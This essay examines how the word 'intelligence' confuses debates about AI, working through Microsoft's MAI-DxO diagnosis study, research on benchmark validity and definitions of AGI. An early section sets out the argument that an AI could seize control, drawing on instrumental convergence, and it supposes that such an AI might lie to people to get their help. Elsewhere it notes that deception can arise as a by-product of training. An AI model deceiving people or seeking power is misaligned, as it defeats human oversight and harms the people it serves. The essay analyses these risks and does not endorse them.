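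Reasoning can't supply information that the available evidence doesn't contain. Even the best card player can't work out the top card of a well-shuffled deck. Pinker makes this point with Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and momentum of every particle and can calculate the whole future. Real minds have to collect knowledge bit by bit and test explanations against the world. A superhuman doctor might need fewer blood tests than an ordinary one, but would still need some.

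Acting on an idea also takes time and materials. Pinker quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines an AI that instantly designs a better chip to run on. Making the chip still takes factories, energy and supplies from all over the world. Suppose a new chip takes 24 months to develop, with six months of thinking and 18 of building and testing. An AI that did the thinking instantly would cut the total only to 18 months. It could probably also shorten the building by planning it better, but someone has to show by how much.

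A superhuman reasoner needn't be free from error, either. Mitchell doubts that a machine could combine the flexibility of a human mind with the speed and precision of a computer. She cites Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer could add fast and answered "perhaps not", since people can't use their own neurons to add up a grocery bill. Language models partly support his answer, because they have made mistakes in simple sums while running on chips that add almost perfectly. But they can easily avoid this limit by writing a program to do the sum, as GPT-6 did with tax returns.

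Critics make the opposite mistake when they infer that an AI must be harmless if it isn't all-powerful. An armed robber is dangerous without being all-powerful. Pinker writes that without human cooperation an AI would be "an impotent brain in a vat", but companies already let AI agents change their software and databases, and a machine that needs help can ask for it, pay for it or lie to get it.

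### What each argument needs

A careful argument for the risk has to specify abilities and probabilities:

1. An AI could become much better than people at whatever it takes to gain control, such as persuasion, planning and breaking into computers.
2. With the information, equipment and help it would really have, it could use these abilities before anyone stopped it.
3. Given how developers train such systems, there is a substantial chance that its goals would conflict with ours.
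4. Pursuing those goals would give it a strong enough reason to take control.

The AI needn't be superintelligent for this. Dung notes that superiority in a few strategically important areas might be enough. The orthogonality thesis supports the third premise only by showing that we can't rule out bad goals in advance. The rest of the support has to come from studying how training shapes what systems do.

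The fourth premise usually rests on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different final goals will want some of the same means, such as survival, resources and power. Showing that most goals would lead an AI to seize power from humanity is harder than showing why a paperclip AI might want more steel. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds that nobody has given a satisfactory general proof that power is such a means, or even a satisfactory formal statement of the claim. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the leading defences and concludes that none supports a version strong enough for the argument about existential risk. Both papers criticise the case for the premise, but the premise could still be true of the systems that developers build.

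The argument that AI will be safe because it is intelligent needs to be just as specific. An AI able to overpower us would plausibly understand what we want, but defenders of the argument also have to show that developers can make it care about this, can do so before it is able to resist correction, and will do so. Pinker quotes Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down", because that is what building bridges means. Engineers have every reason to want a bridge to stay up, but bridges have sometimes fallen down anyway. Engineers learned a lot from those collapses, whereas a developer who lost control of a superintelligent AI might not get a second try.

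## Ways to keep the meanings apart

According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in October 2026 that the AI system MAI-DxO had solved difficult medical cases more than twice as often as general physicians did. Suppose a man reads this and tells his daughter, "This model is smarter than any doctor," and she disagrees. He may mean that it is good at solving puzzling cases, and she may mean that it isn't safe to rely on. Four methods can help them find out what they disagree about.

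### Ban the word

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute verbal when people agree on the relevant facts and differ only about the language. He borrows an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. People who agree about every movement may still argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. Chalmers suggests this test:

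1. Ban the word that may be causing the trouble.
2. Look for a sentence without it that the two people still disagree about. It has to be part of the original dispute, so that if they settled it, they would settle the original dispute too.
3. If they find such a sentence, they have a real disagreement and can discuss that. If they can't, they were probably arguing only about the word.

Eliezer Yudkowsky gives similar advice, and calls it "taboo" after a party game in which a player has to get a partner to say a word without using it or certain related words. *Rationalist Taboo*, a page on the forum LessWrong, bans synonyms too, so the father can't switch to "cleverer". In *Replace the Symbol with the Substance*, Yudkowsky recommends describing a thing as if we were seeing it for the first time. A baseball bat, for example, becomes a tapering wooden rod that someone can grip at one end and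 swing.

If the father couldn't use the word "smarter", he might say that the system finds the right disease more often than family doctors do in difficult cases. His daughter accepts this but points out that the system can't press on his stomach to see where it hurts, and he agrees. If they have nothing to add, their dispute was verbal. But suppose he says he would follow the system's advice over his doctor's about his chest pains, and she thinks this would be dangerous. Then they have a real disagreement, which evidence about chest pains could help to settle.

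The test can also reveal when people only appear to agree. Two hospital managers might both call the system smarter than any doctor, then discover that one wants to use it for second opinions and the other wants to dismiss half the staff.

Someone might agree about everything the system can do and still ask whether it is *really* smarter. Chalmers finds it hard to see what could depend on the answer, apart from facts about how people use the word. He would rather start from what we want to use a concept for. The father wants to know whose advice to follow, and he can find that out without deciding which ability to call "smart". If people offer rival definitions, Chalmers gives each its own label, such as "smart₁" and "smart₂", and applies the same test.

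The method's main weakness is that the word itself sometimes matters, as in laws and contracts. Aguilera Briones recounts that in October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that some of Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI and a panel of independent experts confirmed it. The companies' lawyers could hardly stop using the term "AGI" while those rights depended on it. In April 2026, the companies changed the terms, making Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and no longer tying the remaining payments to technological milestones.

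Chalmers also mentions a rarer problem. If "good" were the only moral word in a language, people who banned it couldn't state their moral disagreements, although those disagreements would still be real. But English has plenty of other ways to describe what a doctor or a machine can do.

### Replace the word

Victoria Krakovna recommends saying "capabilities" or "competence" instead of "intelligence" when discussing catastrophic risks from AI. When people hear "intelligence", they may argue about consciousness, or dismiss the risks because nobody can define the word. But a system that can break into a power station's computers is dangerous whether or not it understands what a power station is. Krakovna would still use "intelligence" when the question is whether a system has real understanding.

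The objection is that "capabilities" sounds like a list from which developers can pick, which suggests that they could build an AI without the capability to deceive. Krakovna accepts that the word may give this impression, but thinks that deception can arise as a side effect of making a system useful and good at modelling the world. A program that learns to play chess well may learn to set traps, because that is part of playing well. A medical chatbot that is good at persuading patients to take their pills could probably also persuade them to buy pills they don't need.

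Changing the word doesn't settle how far developers can separate such skills, which is a question about training. With the new word, the father's claim becomes "This model has greater capabilities than any doctor," which avoids the question of whether the model understands illness but still doesn't specify what the model does better.

### Specify the claim

The daughter could ask her father to name the task, the conditions, the comparison group and the error rate he would accept. The details of Microsoft's study come from ifeng's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) and International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026):

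| | What the study compared |
|---|---|
| Task | Choosing tests and finding the disease in 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* |
| Conditions | A simulation based on past cases, in which the doctors could look things up |
| Comparison group | General physicians |
| Error rate | About 17% for MAI-DxO and 64% for the doctors |

General physicians would send many such patients to a specialist, so beating them doesn't support "any doctor".

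The father's claim should also be about the whole MAI-DxO system, not "this model". In MAI-DxO, a single model takes the roles of five doctors. One ranks the three most likely diseases, one chooses up to three tests per round, one looks for evidence against the favoured diagnosis, one tracks the cost and one checks the work. ifeng describes a patient with weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 on its own concentrated on nerve disorders and never found the cause. MAI-DxO identified that the patient had had a gastric bypass and ate little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

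He can't learn from the study what error rate to accept. Being wrong 17% of the time may be fine for a second opinion on a baffling case, but not for a system that starts treatment by itself. The kind of error also matters. If one in 1,000 people with headaches has a brain tumour, a system that sends everyone home misses every tumour but is wrong only 0.1% of the time.

The weakness of this method is that making a claim more precise may make it less relevant to what people want to know. The father wants to know about his own chest pains, but the precise claim is about 304 published cases. Microsoft plans to let real patients use the system at an American medical centre, but he may not be much like them either.

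### Write out the linking premise

To get from the published cases to his own, the father needs a linking premise, such as "systems that beat general physicians on difficult published cases also beat them on ordinary patients." Once he writes it down, his daughter can ask for evidence. She might suspect that a system tested only on difficult cases would look for scurvy in people who are just tired.

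Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, tested a similar premise, that models which do well in medical exams can apply the same knowledge to patients. They used MedQA, a benchmark made from questions for the US medical licensing exam. They matched each question to ten real hospital records in which the doctor's assessment and plan mentioned the same drug or diagnosis. Here are three of the seven models:

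| | Exam questions right | Real cases right | Real cases right when it had got the matching question right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |

If a right answer in the exam guaranteed success with similar patients, every figure in the last column would be 100%. For GPT-4, a right answer raised the figure only from 28% to 29%. Across the seven models, the increase ranged from 1 to 14 points. The correlation between exam scores and real-case scores in Alaa and colleagues' figures is close to zero (−0.06), although they call the relationship modest.

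GPT-4 often gave no answer for the real cases, and two cases with the same diagnosis may differ in other ways. The models are also old, so the figures don't show how well a current system would do. They are still a good reason not to take the premise for granted. Examiners have spent decades refining these exams by observing how human candidates perform, and that experience doesn't automatically apply to a machine.

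Asking for evidence can fail because there may be none when someone has to decide, and because a critic can always demand more. Patients usually trust a new doctor without first requiring evidence that she can treat their particular illness. A fair critic says in advance what evidence would be enough.

### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

The name of a test can hide a premise linking its scores to an ability. If researchers call MedQA a test of medical knowledge, readers will assume that a high score means a model has knowledge it can use. Psychologists ask whether a test has *construct validity*, meaning that its scores are good evidence about what it is supposed to measure. A spelling test presented as an intelligence test would have poor construct validity, even with careful marking.

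Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. Their 29 expert reviewers found large gaps:

| | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark was meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with people's | 32.4% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results | 16.0% |

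Of the definitions the articles gave, 47.8% were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate because pairs of reviewers who read the same articles agreed only moderately. A benchmark can be valid even if its designers never argued that it was, but then its users have to check its validity themselves.

Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones. A benchmark may also test an extra skill by accident. For example, a model could find the right diagnosis but lose the mark for not following the required format. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such skills separately and defining exactly what the benchmark covers and leaves out.

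*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) used the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test whether benchmarks measure the abilities they are named for. If tests of reasoning and tests of knowledge measure different things, two reasoning tests should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but often they didn't. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, a shared answer format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did.

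BBQ is a test meant to measure social bias. One question describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that picks the man may be biased, or it may just reason badly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests.

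These results don't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability, since newer and larger models tend to be better at both. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for models' general ability. Still, readers can't tell from the name of a "reasoning" benchmark alone whether a model did well on it because of its reasoning.

### Judging definitions of AGI

Definitions need checking as well as tests. Aguilera Briones proposes a framework that rates each definition of AGI as low, partial or high on five questions:

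1. Can people turn it into a test whose result competent judges would agree on?
2. Does it require success across a broad range of tasks fixed in advance, or in unfamiliar conditions?
3. Does it specify whether the AI has to set its own goals?
4. Does it specify whom or what the AI has to match?
5. Will the same rule still mean the same thing later?

The framework has no total score. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies that a system meets the definition, who can check or appeal, and who can change the rules.

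Aguilera Briones then considers the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The verdicts use evidence from 2024 and 2025:

| What the definition counts | Were those systems AGI? |
|---|---|
| Performance on a chosen set of tasks | Yes, if the set is broad enough |
| Doing most economically valuable work | Undecided without evidence that AI can replace workers broadly |
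| Position on Google DeepMind's scale of levels | No, only "Emerging" |
| Matching an adult across ten mental abilities | No, mainly because of poor memory |
| Learning new skills efficiently | No, because of low scores on ARC-AGI-2 |

Much of the conflict comes from the phrase "well-educated adult". Under the first definition, an AI can qualify by beating such an adult at writing, programming and analysis. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same phrase but require the AI to match the adult in all ten abilities, so a system that can't store new memories fails, however well it writes.

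Some of this evidence is out of date. The best competition entry in 2025 scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, while the best models now score above 90%. New scores can change whether a system counts as intelligent under one definition, but the definitions still differ.

Most of the five questions have no clear answer in the father's claim. It names no tasks and doesn't specify whether the system has to decide for itself what to ask a patient. "Any doctor" could mean a typical doctor or the best specialist in each field. Anyone auditing the claim would also record that Microsoft both built and studied the system. This doesn't make the result false, but it is a reason for other researchers to repeat the comparison.

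The framework's main weakness is that people can't use it to decide which definition to adopt. Aguilera Briones also did all the scoring alone, so it is unclear whether other judges would give the same ratings.

### The case for keeping the word

"Intelligence" at least suggests what planning, reasoning and learning have in common, whereas "capabilities" could also include lifting a heavy box. When someone says AI is becoming more intelligent, people understand that many mental abilities are improving together, which is roughly what benchmark scores show. A list of thirty scores would be more precise, but few people would remember it.

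A replacement word can also become as vague as "intelligence". Alaa and colleagues observe that researchers treat models' "capabilities" as hidden traits without operational definitions, much as psychologists treat intelligence. "Competence" already has more than one meaning. Chomsky contrasts it with performance, but a competent nurse is one who performs well on the ward. If companies competed to have the most "capable" model, people would soon argue about that word too.

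Nguyen thinks separate terms for the different sides of intelligence would make debates more precise. He keeps the word "intelligence" for a group of features that vary by degree, including learning, planning, reasoning and efficiency. He doesn't expect clearer terms to end disagreements. The father and daughter could agree on every figure and still disagree about how much risk to take with his chest pains.

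It seems reasonable to use the word "intelligence" only when little depends on its exact sense. A headline can call MAI-DxO smart if the article explains what it is good at. A hospital buying the system should have a contract that specifies which patients the system is for, what it may do without a doctor's approval, and how often it may miss a serious illness.
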